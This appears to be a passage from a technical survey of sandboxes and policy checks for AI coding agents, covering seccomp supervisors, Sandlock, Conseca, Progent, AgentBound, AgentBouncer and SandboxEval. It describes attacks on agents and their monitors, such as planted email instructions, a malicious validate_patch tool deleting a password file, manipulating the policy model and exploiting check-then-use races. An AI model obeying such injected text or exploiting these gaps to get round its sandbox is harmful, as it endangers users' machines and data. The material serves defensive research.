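4. The supervisor asks the kernel whether the cookie is still valid. If the thread has died or a signal has interrupted its call, the supervisor discards what it read.
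5. The supervisor replies, and the thread wakes up with the result.

The supervisor can give three replies:

| Reply | What happens | Is it safe after reading the script's memory? |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | The script gets an error number | Yes, because the call never runs |
| Perform | The supervisor does the operation and supplies the result | Yes, if the supervisor uses only its own copy of the arguments |
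| Continue | The kernel carries out the original call | No, unless another control would stop an unsafe version of it |

The cookie check protects against reused thread IDs. A thread can die after making a call, and the kernel may give its ID to a new thread in an unrelated program. Without the check, the supervisor could read that program's memory and base its decision on it.

If the supervisor exits or crashes, the kernel rejects forwarded calls with `ENOSYS`, the error for a call that doesn't exist.

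### Why "continue" is unsafe and a private copy is not

Suppose the supervisor reads 192.0.2.10 from the script's memory and replies "continue". The kernel then reads the address from the script's memory again to carry out the original call. If a second thread has replaced it with an attacker's address between the two reads, the kernel connects to the attacker. Checking the cookie doesn't detect the change, because the first thread is still waiting in the same call and the cookie is still valid. Having the supervisor read the address a second time doesn't help, because the other thread can change it after the last check.

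For this reason, the Linux manual page warns that user notification "can not be used to implement a security policy". Under its guidance, a supervisor may use "continue" only when another control, or the kernel itself, will block the call if its arguments change. Landlock can provide this control for files because it checks the file itself, not the path in the script's memory.

The manual's argument doesn't apply when the supervisor performs the call from a private copy. In the example, the supervisor copies the address into its own memory, where the script can't change it, and checks the copy. It then duplicates the script's socket descriptor with `pidfd_getfd` and connects the duplicate to the copied address. Both descriptors refer to the same socket, so this connects the script's socket too. The supervisor replies with 0, the value for success. A second thread can still overwrite the original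 address, but nothing will read it again.

The same approach works for opening files. Linux 5.9 and later let a supervisor open a file and place the descriptor directly in the script's process. A private copy of the path stops the script from changing the path the supervisor uses, but another process can still redirect a symbolic link on it. The supervisor can avoid this by following the path one directory at a time and checking each step, as Garfinkel describes.

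Performing a call for the script has its own risk, because the kernel applies the supervisor's permissions instead of the script's. A mistake by the supervisor can give the script a file it could not have opened itself. Some paths also refer to different places depending on the process that opens them. `/proc/self/cwd`, for example, is the current directory of whichever process opens it, so a supervisor that uses this path unchanged would open its own current directory instead of the script's.

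`execve` can't work this way, because it replaces the program inside the process that calls it. A supervisor that checks a command's arguments before the command starts needs another way to keep them from changing.

### Dividing the work in Sandlock

Sandlock, which Wang and Zheng presented in May 2026, combines these pieces in a sandbox for agents. It makes each decision at the earliest point where the answer is reliable. AgentBouncer uses the same kernel feature.

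| What the policy controls | What enforces it |
|---|---|
| Directories, TCP ports, signals to other processes | Landlock |
| System calls that are never allowed | Seccomp filter |
| Connections to named hosts, UDP traffic, number of processes, captured file changes | Supervisor |
| HTTP methods and paths | A local proxy, to which the supervisor redirects the connection |
| Anything that none of these can decide without a race | Nothing, so Sandlock refuses it |

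The kernel handles the first two rows without involving the supervisor, so ordinary file reads stay fast. If a policy limits only the TCP port, Landlock enforces that too. The supervisor gets involved when the policy names a host. Sandlock's new process doesn't start the script until the supervisor is attached, so the script can't make any calls before then.

Sandlock looks up each permitted host name once, when the sandbox starts, and uses those addresses for the rest of the run, so an attacker who controls a domain can't get it approved at one address and then point it at another, such as a machine on the user's own network. The drawbacks are that a policy can't use a wildcard such as `*.example.com`, and a long run could lose access to a site whose address changes.

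### A function that tightens the policy

The developer who embeds Sandlock in an agent can supply a function in Python or Rust, which the supervisor runs when the script makes certain calls. The function can allow the call, refuse it with a chosen error, or allow it and flag it for review. It can also remove permissions for the rest of the run. This simplified version cuts off the network when a test program starts:

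```
def on_event(event, ctx):
    if event.syscall == "execve" and event.argv_contains("jest"):
        ctx.restrict_network([])
    return 0
```

Suppose an agent sends `npm install && npm test` as one line, and the tests use Jest, a JavaScript test runner. The function can give the two parts different permissions without splitting the line, because it runs when the shell or npm tries to start Jest. It can't restore network access later, so a second install would still need a new sandbox.

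The function needs the arguments of `execve`, which are in the script's memory. Sandlock first uses `ptrace`, the call that debuggers use to control other programs, to stop every thread and process that could change that memory. It also tracks the creation of new processes, so that a script can't start one that keeps running. It then reads the arguments and lets the kernel continue. If the machine's settings forbid this use of `ptrace`, Sandlock refuses the `execve` call.

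Freezing ensures that the function receives the real arguments, but those may still be a poor guide to what a program does. Hostile code can copy `curl` to a file with another name or include its own download code. In the example, a malicious package could start its own program under a name that the function doesn't check for and keep the network access. Wang and Zheng therefore use arguments only as a signal for tightening the policy, and rely on Landlock, seccomp and the network rules for containment. They never pass file paths to the function, because Landlock can check those without a race.

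### File changes that the user can undo

Sandlock can also hold back a script's changes to files. When the script writes to a file, the supervisor redirects the write to a separate directory and leaves the original unchanged. If the script reads the file again, it gets the changed version. After the run, the user or the agent's software can apply the changes, discard them, or set them aside for inspection.

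Sandlock captures file changes before they are applied, so the user can undo harm that write permissions don't prevent, such as a script deleting uncommitted work in its own project. But someone has to notice the damage before applying the changes, and Sandlock doesn't capture network activity. If a script uploads a file and then deletes it, discarding the changes restores the file but doesn't undo the upload.

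Sandlock can also use BranchFS, a filesystem that does the capturing itself, so the script's file calls don't have to go through the supervisor one by one.

### Separate policies in a pipeline

In an example Sandlock pipeline from Wang and Zheng, `cat` reads a private file and passes the text to `tr`, which converts it to capitals. Only `cat` has permission to read the file's folder. An attacker who takes over `tr` can see the text that arrives through the pipe but can't open any files in the folder.

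An agent could use this to separate a step that reads web pages from one that can send email. The kernel would enforce the separation even if a planted instruction misled the model. However, Sandlock doesn't check what goes through the pipe, so a hijacked step could still write a message that misleads the next one. The developer also has to find a workable way to divide the task, and some tasks may not have one.

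### What Sandlock costs

Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock on a workstation with a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 5500U processor, 8 GB of memory and Linux 6.18. They call the evaluation preliminary.

| Test | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running `/bin/echo` | – | About 6 ms, of which 5 ms is added | About 44 times Sandlock's time |
| Redis writes (SET) per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 76% of the speed without a sandbox |
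| Redis reads (GET) per second | 73,900 | 74,200 | About 76% of the speed without a sandbox |
| Network round trip through the supervisor, median | 20 µs | 55 µs | 19 µs, with no supervisor |

The database Redis runs at nearly the same speed with Sandlock as with no sandbox, and the small differences are within the normal variation between runs. Redis spends its time on reads and writes that do not go through the supervisor, so the result shows that unsupervised calls run at full speed but gives little information about how much supervision slows a call.

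The network test measured that overhead directly, because every message went through the supervisor. The supervisor added about 35 microseconds to a typical round trip, and the slowest 1% of round trips took at least 114 microseconds, up from 33. This delay makes no practical difference to a language model call, which takes 0.1 to 10 seconds. It could matter for a build that makes many thousands of supervised file calls, but Wang and Zheng give no timings for one. They ran Python, `make`, Node.js and pytest unmodified, after granting each tool access to its temporary directories.

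In an earlier experiment, reported in *Programmable System Call Security with eBPF*, Jia, Zhu and colleagues (2023) forwarded every system call from six servers to a supervisor, which reduced throughput by 32 to 65%. When a seccomp filter handled the common calls and forwarded only the rest, the loss was 5 to 52%. The loss depends mostly on how many calls the policy leaves to the supervisor, which supports Sandlock's approach of forwarding as few as possible.

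Sandlock also passed all ten of its enforcement checks. It blocked reads and writes outside the permitted directories, a connection to an unlisted host, and one pipeline step's attempt to read another's private folder. It enforced process and memory limits and allowed the matching legitimate operations. The checks used ordinary requests with known answers and did not try to exploit a race condition or attack the supervisor, so they show that the rules work as written but not how well they hold up against an attacker.

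Kernel bugs are outside Sandlock's scope, and Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM for running hostile code from many customers on one machine. Attackers could also target the supervisor, since it reads data the script controls and runs outside the script's sandbox. Syd, another Linux sandbox that checks calls at run time, can put its own process under the same Landlock rules as the script. An attacker who takes over that process is still confined to the permitted files and ports.

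### Programmable filters inside the kernel

A supervisor is slow mainly because the processor switches from the script to the supervisor and back for each forwarded call. A filter inside the kernel avoids these switches, but seccomp filters use the original BPF language, so they can't read the script's memory or keep data between calls. BPF's successor, eBPF, can keep data between calls and use selected kernel functions.

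Jia and colleagues modified Linux 5.15 so that seccomp would accept eBPF filters. These filters can count calls, limit how often a script makes them, and change the rules when a program moves from one stage to the next. For example, a filter that keeps state between calls can allow the `execve` that starts Python and block any later one.

These filters can also check paths and network addresses. The standard eBPF functions for reading a program's memory don't prevent check-then-use races, so the team added new ones that either copy the data to memory only the kernel can access or stop the program from changing it during the call. The filters can then enforce a rule such as "no network access after the script has read the key file" without a supervisor.

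| | Ordinary seccomp filter | Supervisor | Seccomp with eBPF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it read paths and addresses? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can it remember earlier calls? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Processor cycles for one `getppid` call (244 with no filter) | 329 when optimised | 15,045 | 332 |
| Does it work on a standard kernel? | Yes | Yes | No |

In the modified kernel, an ordinary user can install an eBPF filter under the same `no_new_privs` condition as a normal filter. The eBPF filter can read a program's memory only if the user has permission to debug that program. An administrator can also restrict the feature to privileged processes.

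The standard kernel did not include this change when Jia and colleagues published their paper. Seccomp translates its filters into eBPF internally, but it doesn't let users supply their own eBPF filters. The team describes the proposal as very controversial among kernel developers. In 2018, seccomp's maintainer asked for an "overwhelmingly good reason" to move beyond the older filter language. Developers also worry that a hostile user could write a filter that exploits a flaw in the code that checks eBPF programs before they run.

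This does not seem to have changed. In August 2026, Rossi and colleagues still described seccomp and eBPF as separate mechanisms, and their tool, SysComb, runs its eBPF programs outside seccomp. The filters that Linux 7.0 added for io_uring also use the older language, classic BPF.

Administrators can already use eBPF in other ways, such as through SysComb or by running eBPF programs at the kernel's built-in security checks, after the kernel has identified the file or socket. Loading programs there generally requires root access or the `CAP_BPF` permission, according to Wang and Zheng. A company that manages its own servers can grant a launcher that permission. A launcher that runs as an ordinary user on a developer's laptop can't load these programs, so it needs a supervisor for decisions that depend on a network address or on what the script did earlier.

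## Using a language model to write or apply the policy

A supervisor can pause a system call and examine its arguments, but it needs a rule for when to allow the call. For generated code, that rule depends on the task, which the user describes in ordinary language. A language model can read the description and estimate which operations the task requires. It can write the policy in advance and leave enforcement to ordinary software, which isn't vulnerable to prompt injection. The model can also judge operations as they happen, when more information is available, but then its mistakes directly allow or block operations.

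### Writing a policy from the user's request

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) presents Conseca, a system that writes a new policy for each request. A language model writes the policy from the request, the documentation for the agent's tools, some example policies, and context that the developer considers safe from tampering by outsiders. In the prototype, this context includes the user's name, the date, email addresses, and the names of files and directories. It excludes the contents of files and emails, so an instruction planted in an email can't influence the policy.

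For each tool, the model writes whether the agent may use it, the conditions on its arguments, and a reason in plain English. Suppose Alice asks her agent to find unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. The resulting policy forbids deleting email and lets the agent send it only from Alice, only to addresses at `work.com`, and only with "urgent" in the subject. Ordinary code then checks each command the agent proposes against these conditions. If the code refuses a command, it returns the reason so that the agent can try something else.

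Conseca's conditions are regular expressions, which are easy to get wrong. A search for `@work.com` also matches `eve@work.com.example.net` unless the pattern marks the end of the address. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest that a later version could use simpler conditions, such as checking how a value ends. Conseca also checks each command separately, so it can't limit the agent to a single email, as Sapien's rules can.

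Tsai and Bagdasarian tried the prototype on 20 file and email tasks, five times each. On average, the agent completed 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.2 under a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, 12.0 with Conseca, and none under a fixed policy that forbade all changes. They then planted an email telling the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, where the user had asked the agent to do whatever the urgent emails requested. They call these results preliminary, and one planted email is not enough to estimate an attack success rate.

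Keeping outside text away from the model limits what it can plan for. If Alice asks the agent to carry out the tasks in her manager's email, the model has to write the policy without knowing what those tasks are. The developer can also misjudge what is safe to show the model. File names on Alice's own computer are probably harmless, but if a coding agent downloads a stranger's repository, the stranger chose the file names and can have put an instruction in one.

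### Changing the policy as the agent learns more

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets a model revise the policy during the run. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email. The first policy permits only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to the chat service Slack, so the model proposes permission to read emails and post to Slack. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model allows posts only to that name. But one of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the model mistakes this instruction for part of the task, it may also propose permission to send email.

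Progent therefore treats new permissions differently from removed ones. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A revised policy P′ counts as a narrowing if:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A narrowing takes effect immediately. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. For example, changing the only allowed message recipient from Alice to Bob is an expansion, even though the number of recipients stays the same, because the new policy allows a call that the old one did not.

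An SMT solver makes this comparison. It is a program that checks whether logical conditions can all be true together, and here it searches for a tool call that P′ allows and P refuses. If there is none, the change narrows the policy. A planted instruction can fool the model that writes the policy, but the solver will still detect the added permission. Approval for an expansion can come from a person, from rules for particular tools, or from a setting that accepts or refuses every expansion.

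Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo tasks and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, another set of tasks with planted instructions. Task success stayed about the same on both. Most of the attacks that still worked on ASB used tools with names and descriptions similar to those of tools the task needed.

Shi and colleagues got these results with the setting that accepts every expansion, to represent a careless user. The results therefore measure how well the model selected permissions but don't test the protection that comes from refusing expansions. The first policy, with no later changes, reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%. Attacks written to influence the policy model, such as an instruction to allow all tools, raised the rate only slightly.

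No attack succeeded when a careful person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. Only 6% of changes were expansions, so the reviewer had few to read. But Shi and colleagues assumed the reviewer would always reject malicious addresses and never allow payments to unrestricted recipients. In Anthropic's experiment with professional testers, most people approved a clearly dangerous command.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on a correct policy, and that hostile tool results could loosen the policy through its updates. The solver addresses this loosening only if someone refuses the harmful expansions, and it can't detect whether the original policy was too broad.

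### Permissions for a tool server

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent, such as tools for reading files or looking up places on a map. It often runs on the user's own machine with all the user's permissions. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each server a list of permissions, much like an Android app's.

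A model writes this list from the server's source code and documentation, without seeing the user's task. It chooses from a fixed set of permissions, such as reading files, running commands and making outgoing connections. It produces five drafts, which a second model merges.

The list might include permission to read files without specifying which ones. When the agent starts the server, the user chooses the directories and sites. AgentBound then runs the server in a Docker container with access to only those directories and the permitted environment variables, and firewall rules block all network addresses except those of the chosen sites. The container installs the server's package before the firewall rules take effect, so a hostile installation script would have unrestricted network access.

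Bühler and colleagues sent generated lists to the maintainers of 96 popular servers, about three quarters of whom never replied. Maintainers accepted 17 lists and rejected 4, which Bühler and colleagues report as an accuracy of 80.9%. This excludes 4 lists still under discussion.

Two of the researchers also wrote lists by hand for 48 servers, and the model's lists matched theirs exactly for 28. Of the 29 differences across the other servers, 23 were permissions the model left out. Most of its errors were therefore more likely to break a server than to give it excess access.

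In tests with malicious servers, the container kept one from reading an SSH key and another from contacting an attacker's address. It couldn't stop a time-telling server whose description contained instructions for the agent to redirect cryptocurrency payments. That server stayed within its permissions, because the agent made the payment through a different tool that was allowed to make payments. The container added up to about 400 milliseconds to a server's start-up and less than a millisecond to each operation.

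### What a tool call doesn't reveal

Like Sapien, Conseca and Progent check only the agent's tool calls. They can block an email to the wrong person, but if they allow `python3 build.py`, they can't control which files the script deletes. Christodorescu and colleagues warn that enforcing a policy only at tool calls can leave gaps.

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes an attacker who supplies a tool called `validate_patch`. The tool checks a code change, as described, but also deletes `/etc/gshadow`, which stores the machine's group passwords. The agent's request and the tool's result both look normal, so a check limited to the request and result can prevent the deletion only by refusing a tool that appears useful.

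AgentBound's container confines the server's process, so it would limit which files this tool could reach. But the server's permissions stay the same for every task. A server that runs shell commands needs broad access for a large build, and the user would have to restrict it to fewer directories and sites when the next task is to correct a README file.

### How AgentBouncer decides

AgentBouncer, which Joos and Pradel presented in November 2026, checks system calls and takes the user's task into account. A seccomp filter uses user notification to forward calls that involve files, programs, the network or other processes to a supervisor. The supervisor turns each call into an access request, which gives the operation, the resource and, for files, whether the program wants to read or write:

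```
open("/dev/null", write)
```

A `connect` call contains only an address and a port, so AgentBouncer forces outgoing traffic through a proxy that decrypts web requests. The access request then includes the method, the full URL and any data the program is sending. For other TCP connections, only the host and port are available.

AgentBouncer looks for a decision in this order:

1. If the model has already judged the same request during this task, its decision still applies.
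2. If the request matches the fixed profile, AgentBouncer allows it. The profile has 60 records, all of which grant access that most commands need, such as running programs in `/bin` or reading libraries in `/lib`.
3. If the model has approved a whole directory or group of web addresses that includes the resource, AgentBouncer allows the request.
4. Otherwise, it asks the model.

Steps 1 and 3 use two caches, which AgentBouncer empties after each task. The cache of wider approvals helps with commands that touch many similar files. For example, when a test run first writes to its temporary folder, the model can approve all later writes there.

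For each new request, the model receives the user's task, the current tool call, the tool's description and the agent's stated reason for the call. It doesn't receive earlier tool output, which could contain text from strangers. It judges whether the operation is necessary for the task and whether it is safe. It should refuse anything unsafe, even if necessary, and allow anything safe and clearly necessary. When the need is less clear, it has to be more certain that the operation is harmless. For instance, it should let an agent write a trial script in `/tmp` even if the script's purpose only becomes clear later.

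Joos and Pradel illustrate this with a request to add a line to `~/.bashrc`, a file of commands that the shell runs when it starts. The model should allow the change if the user asked the agent to add a directory to those the shell searches for programs, because the task requires it. The model should refuse if the user asked for an update to a README file, because that task doesn't need the change, which could let an attacker run code later. A fixed profile would have to allow the change for both tasks or for neither.

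A refusal makes only that system call fail, with a permission error, and the agent receives a note about it afterwards. In the `validate_patch` example, the tool still checks the code change but can't delete the password file, and the agent finishes its task.

### Testing 340 attacks

Joos and Pradel took 17 types of attack from RedCode-Exec, a public collection of risky programs, and used five variations of each. This gave them 85 attack goals, such as overwriting credentials, sending a file to an attacker or opening a remote shell. They combined each goal with a task from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real GitHub issues with hidden tests that check whether a fix works. The attacks reached the agent by four routes:

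- Text added to the task told the agent to run a harmful command as a set-up step.
- A tool like `validate_patch` performed the attack in addition to its advertised job.
- A harmful script was already on the machine, and text added to the task told the agent to run it.
- A script in the repository ran when the agent tested or imported the project.

Joos and Pradel tried every goal by every route, for a total of 340 attacks, and also ran the 85 tasks without attacks. They used mini-swe-agent, a coding agent that works through shell commands, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the model for both the agent and AgentBouncer.

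An evaluation of AgentBouncer compared it with several other defences. Llama Guard, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, was tested on the opening prompt and on individual tool calls. Drift has a model plan the task and checks whether each tool call fits the plan. *AgentSpec* (2025) describes a rule language in which each rule has a trigger, conditions and a response. For example, a rule could require the user to confirm any payment above a certain amount. AgentSentinel monitors the machine during a tool call, uses a model to check events after they occur, and kills the process if the model classifies an event as unsafe.

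| Defence | Attack success rate | Task success rate without attacks | Harmless tool calls that the defence made fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.41% | 71.47% | – |
| Llama Guard on the opening prompt | 84.12% | 75.29% | – |
| Drift | 83.53% | 67.06% | 1.04% |
| AgentSentinel | 33.82% | 76.47% | 2.48% |
| AgentSpec | 28.82% | 63.53% | 25.87% |
| Llama Guard on tool calls | 11.47% | 1.18% | 71.57% |
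| AgentBouncer | 10.59% | 72.94% | 0.25% |
| AgentBouncer's fixed profile alone | 0.00% | 8.24% | 13.91% |

The agent's task success rate was slightly higher with AgentBouncer than with no defence, but the difference is probably chance. Llama Guard, applied to the opening prompt, blocked none of the harmless tasks and so left the agent to work as usual, yet the success rate was almost four percentage points higher than with no defence. Random variation of this size could also hide a small loss caused by AgentBouncer.

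AgentBouncer refused at least one system call in 3.42% of harmless tool calls, but most of those tool calls still worked. In the runs with attacks, about four fifths of the mistaken refusals involved `/etc/passwd`, which commands such as `ls` read to find users' names. When AgentBouncer refused the read, `ls` printed user numbers instead of names. A defence that blocks the whole command would have caused a failure each time.

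### Why the other defences missed attacks

The attack success rates by route show how much depends on what a defence can observe.

| Route | Drift | AgentSpec | AgentSentinel | AgentBouncer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful command in the task | 34.12% | 5.88% | 16.47% | 12.94% |
| Malicious tool | 100.00% | 89.41% | 50.59% | 7.06% |
| Harmful script on the machine | 100.00% | 0.00% | 25.88% | 15.29% |
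| Harmful script in the repository | 100.00% | 20.00% | 42.35% | 7.06% |

Drift stopped about two thirds of the harmful commands in the task but none of the attacks hidden inside a tool or script. When the task included running the harmful script as a check, Drift made that step part of its plan.

AgentSpec did better than AgentBouncer on two routes, for different reasons. Its rules matched most of the harmful commands in the task, but they were based on known RedCode-Exec attacks, so they might miss other ways to cause the same damage. It stopped all the harmful scripts on the machine, and most of those in the repository, because one broad rule blocked every command that ran Python. That rule also blocked the agent's own tests, so the agent often submitted untested fixes.

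AgentSentinel can observe what happens inside a script, but it sometimes acts too late. In the `validate_patch` example, its model classified the deletion as harmful only after the file was gone. In 24 attacks, the full damage occurred before AgentSentinel killed the process, and in 37 others it stopped the attack only after partial damage.

The delay explains only some of the gap between AgentSentinel and AgentBouncer, since 115 attacks succeeded against AgentSentinel in total. AgentSentinel's model also wasn't given the URL or content of a web request, and it classified the connection as safe in 32 of 100 network attacks, compared with 2 for AgentBouncer. AgentSentinel also didn't monitor attempts to kill unrelated processes, so 16 of 20 such attacks succeeded. Making AgentSentinel wait for the model's answer wouldn't fix either problem.

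### The cost of asking a model

When there was no attack, AgentBouncer made an average of 28,167 decisions per task. The fixed profile handled 96.69% of them and the two caches handled 3.28%. The model decided only 7.8 per task, or 0.03%, but these decisions raised the share of tasks completed from 8.24% to 72.94%.

Joos and Pradel estimate that sending every request to the model would take 25.5 hours and cost about $13 per task. With the profile and caches, AgentBouncer added 47 seconds and $0.0036. The typical run went from about 60 to 108 seconds, and model use cost 38% more. The model's answers took about 25 seconds in total. Joos and Pradel don't explain the remaining delay, which could come from forwarding thousands of calls or from ordinary variation between runs.

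AgentSentinel sent its model about 64 queries per task and added more than four times as much delay as AgentBouncer. An extra 47 seconds may not matter when an agent fixes an issue unattended, but a developer waiting for each command would notice it.

### The 36 attacks that succeeded

All attacks failed in 11 of the 17 categories. Most of the 36 attacks that succeeded involved operations that don't look harmful on their own, such as reading a file that may contain sensitive information. AgentBouncer can still stop a later attempt to send that information out. In one attack, the model usually allowed a script to read a configuration file but always blocked it from sending the contents to an unrelated site.

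One type of attack tried to change `~/.bashrc`, and 5 of 20 attempts succeeded even though the tasks gave the agent no reason to edit that file. The access request showed the model that a program was trying to write to the file, but not what it would write. Joos and Pradel suggest including the new content in the request. This would help the model recognise an attack, but it would also let the attacker add more text to the model's input.

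Two attacks succeeded because an earlier approval was too broad. In one, a harmless command tried to read a file under `/sys`, where Linux provides information about the machine, and the model approved reading everything under `/sys`. A malicious tool later read a kernel setting there without needing new approval. The setting wasn't particularly sensitive, but an equally broad approval for a user's home directory could expose credentials.

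An approval can also become outdated. If the model approves running a script and an attacker then changes it, the cached approval still lets the changed script run. Any new operation the script attempts needs its own approval, unless the profile or a cache already covers it.

### Misleading the model

AgentBouncer withholds tool output from its model, but an attacker's text can still appear in or influence the user's task, the tool call and the agent's explanation. The two attack routes that added text to the task had a combined success rate of 14.12%, twice that of the other two. Most of the extra successes involved actions that weren't clearly harmful, which the model allowed more often when the task appeared to request them.

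The added text was meant to make the agent run a command. Shi and colleagues report attacks written specifically to manipulate Progent's model, but Joos and Pradel report none for AgentBouncer's. An attacker who knew about AgentBouncer could invent a convincing reason for a particular file access. Hostile code also controls the file names, URLs and web content that appear in its access requests, so it can include text there meant to manipulate the model.

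Christodorescu and colleagues argue that a check that works 99% of the time still leaves an attacker the remaining 1% to exploit. Repeating an identical request doesn't help the attacker, because AgentBouncer stores refusals for the rest of the task. But hostile code can request a different file or try to send data to another address, and the model has to evaluate each new request.

Joos and Pradel also don't explain how AgentBouncer prevents check-then-use races. The model takes about 3.3 seconds to answer. If AgentBouncer then lets the original call continue, another thread has had plenty of time to replace the approved file path. They report no attempt to exploit this delay.

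### Limits of the comparison

Joos and Pradel tested only one agent, but they repeated the experiment with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the model for both the agent and AgentBouncer. Attack success fell to 7.65% and task success rose to 87.06%, so the method isn't tied to one model. Because they changed both models at once, we can't tell which change reduced the number of successful attacks.

Some of the competing systems also had to be adapted for an automated comparison. AgentSpec's rules were for an agent that mainly ran Python, so they were translated into shell commands. Where AgentSpec would have asked the user, the adapted version refused automatically. Drift was built for a small set of known tools and was modified to work with an unrestricted shell. The systems' own developers might have adapted them better.

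AgentBouncer may have had a small advantage. Its fixed profile contains no rules against known attack targets, but the instructions to its model name likely ones, including `/etc/shadow`, SSH keys and credential files. Although those files are sensible to protect on any machine, the results may be worse for attacks on files that the instructions don't mention.

The result for the fixed profile alone is weak evidence against the sandboxes that people use, because Joos and Pradel designed the profile to leave most task-specific decisions to the model. Without the model, the profile blocked writes to the repository, so the agent couldn't save its fixes. The agent completed 7 of 85 tasks only because the benchmark also accepts a fix that the agent submits without changing the project's files. Joos and Pradel didn't test a profile like Codex's default sandbox, which lets the agent write to the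 project and temporary directories but blocks internet access. Such a profile would probably have allowed many of these tasks and stopped attacks that delete system files or send data out, though not attacks that only read files.

The tasks also make it hard to measure the benefit of a policy that changes with each request. Every legitimate task was to fix an issue in a repository, so the tasks needed similar permissions. Joos and Pradel acknowledge that a fixed policy may be enough for work with a predictable pattern. A better test would include tasks that need unusual access, such as a legitimate change to `~/.bashrc`, and attacks that attempt the same change.

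## Testing whether a sandbox enforces its policy

A policy protects a machine only if the sandbox on that machine enforces it. An older kernel may lack a Landlock feature that the policy relies on. A container may forbid the namespaces that Bubblewrap needs. If setup fails in such a way, the launcher may run the code with no sandbox at all. The policy file looks the same in all these cases, so checking enforcement means running code inside the sandbox and seeing what it can do.

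### Refusing to start or falling back

GitLab runs its agents as automated jobs inside Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime. According to GitLab's documentation, the sandbox works only if the job's container image includes the runtime and the job can create user and mount namespaces. Otherwise, by default, the job runs the agent without the sandbox and logs a warning. Network rules then have no effect, even those set by an administrator, and the agent can reach any address the machine running the job can reach.

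When a sandbox component is missing, GitLab logs a warning and runs the job anyway. It calls this a graceful fallback because work can continue. But people have little reason to read the log of a job that succeeded, so they may miss the warning, and anyone who reads it does so after the code has run.

Administrators can instead make the job fail when the sandbox is unavailable, and projects can't turn this setting off. But the setting depends on the `srt` command in the job, and a project with its own container image or set-up script could replace that command with a program that runs the agent unconfined. GitLab acknowledges that the setting can't guarantee isolation for such projects. A firewall outside the job would still limit what the agent could reach.

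Codex and Sandlock refuse to run if they can't enforce their policies. This is the better default for code that nobody has read, because a failed job prompts someone to fix the problem, while a silent fallback to weaker enforcement can last for months. Falling back is easier to justify if the job already runs in a disposable microVM that holds no credentials.

A launcher can also test the restrictions themselves before each run. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Permission Denied*, a study of how coding agents cope with security restrictions. Small probes checked that every restriction was active, and the run didn't start if any check failed. Such a probe would expose a fake `srt` by finding the network open.

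### The tests in SandboxEval

Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues (2025), in *SandboxEval*, wrote 51 short Python tests, each of which represents something a hostile script might try.

| Group | Tests | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Exposing information | 19 | Read environment variables, list processes, find a file's owner |
| Changing the filesystem | 17 | Create, move or overwrite files, change permissions |
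| Communicating with the outside | 8 | Look up a name, make a web request, log in over SSH |
| Dangerous operations | 7 | Gain administrator rights, fill the disk, shut the machine down |

A test's result is "accessed" if the code runs and returns what it tried to access, "denied" if it fails to do so or gets a permission error, and "unknown" if the outcome is unclear. A test that fails because a library is missing can therefore count as denied, even though the sandbox didn't block it.

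The information tests only read data, so Rabin and colleagues ran them as written. For the other tests, they used safer substitutes in case the sandbox was badly configured. For example, they counted permission to write to a file as the ability to change it, and took the ability to write random bytes in various directories as a sign that a script could fill the disk. They describe these results as indications of risk. The results can be wrong in either direction. Landlock, for instance, may refuse a write that ordinary file permissions allow.

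The team tried the tests on Dyff, an open-source platform for assessing AI models. Dyff runs outsiders' code under gVisor as an ordinary user, with limits on time and resources and almost no network access. It blocked all the tested dangerous operations and attempts at outside communication. The code could write only in `/tmp` and `/proc`, a directory through which the kernel provides information about processes.

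The one problem the tests found was that the container's environment variables included keys and IP addresses, so the team reviewed whether the code needed them. gVisor doesn't prevent that kind of exposure. On a research laptop with no sandbox, all the network tests succeeded, as did the attempts to restart or shut down the machine.

SandboxEval predates current models, and its developers wrote the tests by hand partly because small Code Llama models produced mostly unusable ones. But *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, points out that SandboxEval tests the environment in which generated code runs. A sandbox that blocks a DNS query blocks it whichever model wrote the script, so the tests also apply to code from newer models. The list of tests can still become outdated, because a more capable model may try routes that it doesn't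 cover. For example, none of the 51 tests looks for a local socket such as the one that controls Docker.

### Pairs of checks

A sandbox that blocked every file and connection would do very well on SandboxEval, but no agent could work in it. A practical test plan therefore pairs an operation that must succeed with a similar one that must fail. Suppose a policy lets an agent write in its project, reach a package registry and one paid service through a proxy, and use up to 1 GB of memory. The agent has a placeholder instead of the service's real key. The checks could be:

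| Area | Must succeed | Must fail |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Create and read a file in the project | Read a decoy key in `~/.ssh` |
| Network | Download a package from the registry | Connect directly to a test server that isn't on the allowlist |
| Processes | Start a child process and stop it | Stop a test process outside the sandbox |
| Resource limits | Use 500 MB of memory | Use 1.5 GB of memory |
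| Credentials | Make a request to the paid service with the placeholder | Get the proxy to send the real key to a different server |

A sandbox test needs to check both that permitted operations succeed and that forbidden ones fail, because a machine with no sandbox would pass every check of the first kind and a machine whose network is down would pass every check of the second. GitLab's earlier profile wrongly blocked cloning repositories into `/tmp` and wrongly allowed writes to its own settings file.

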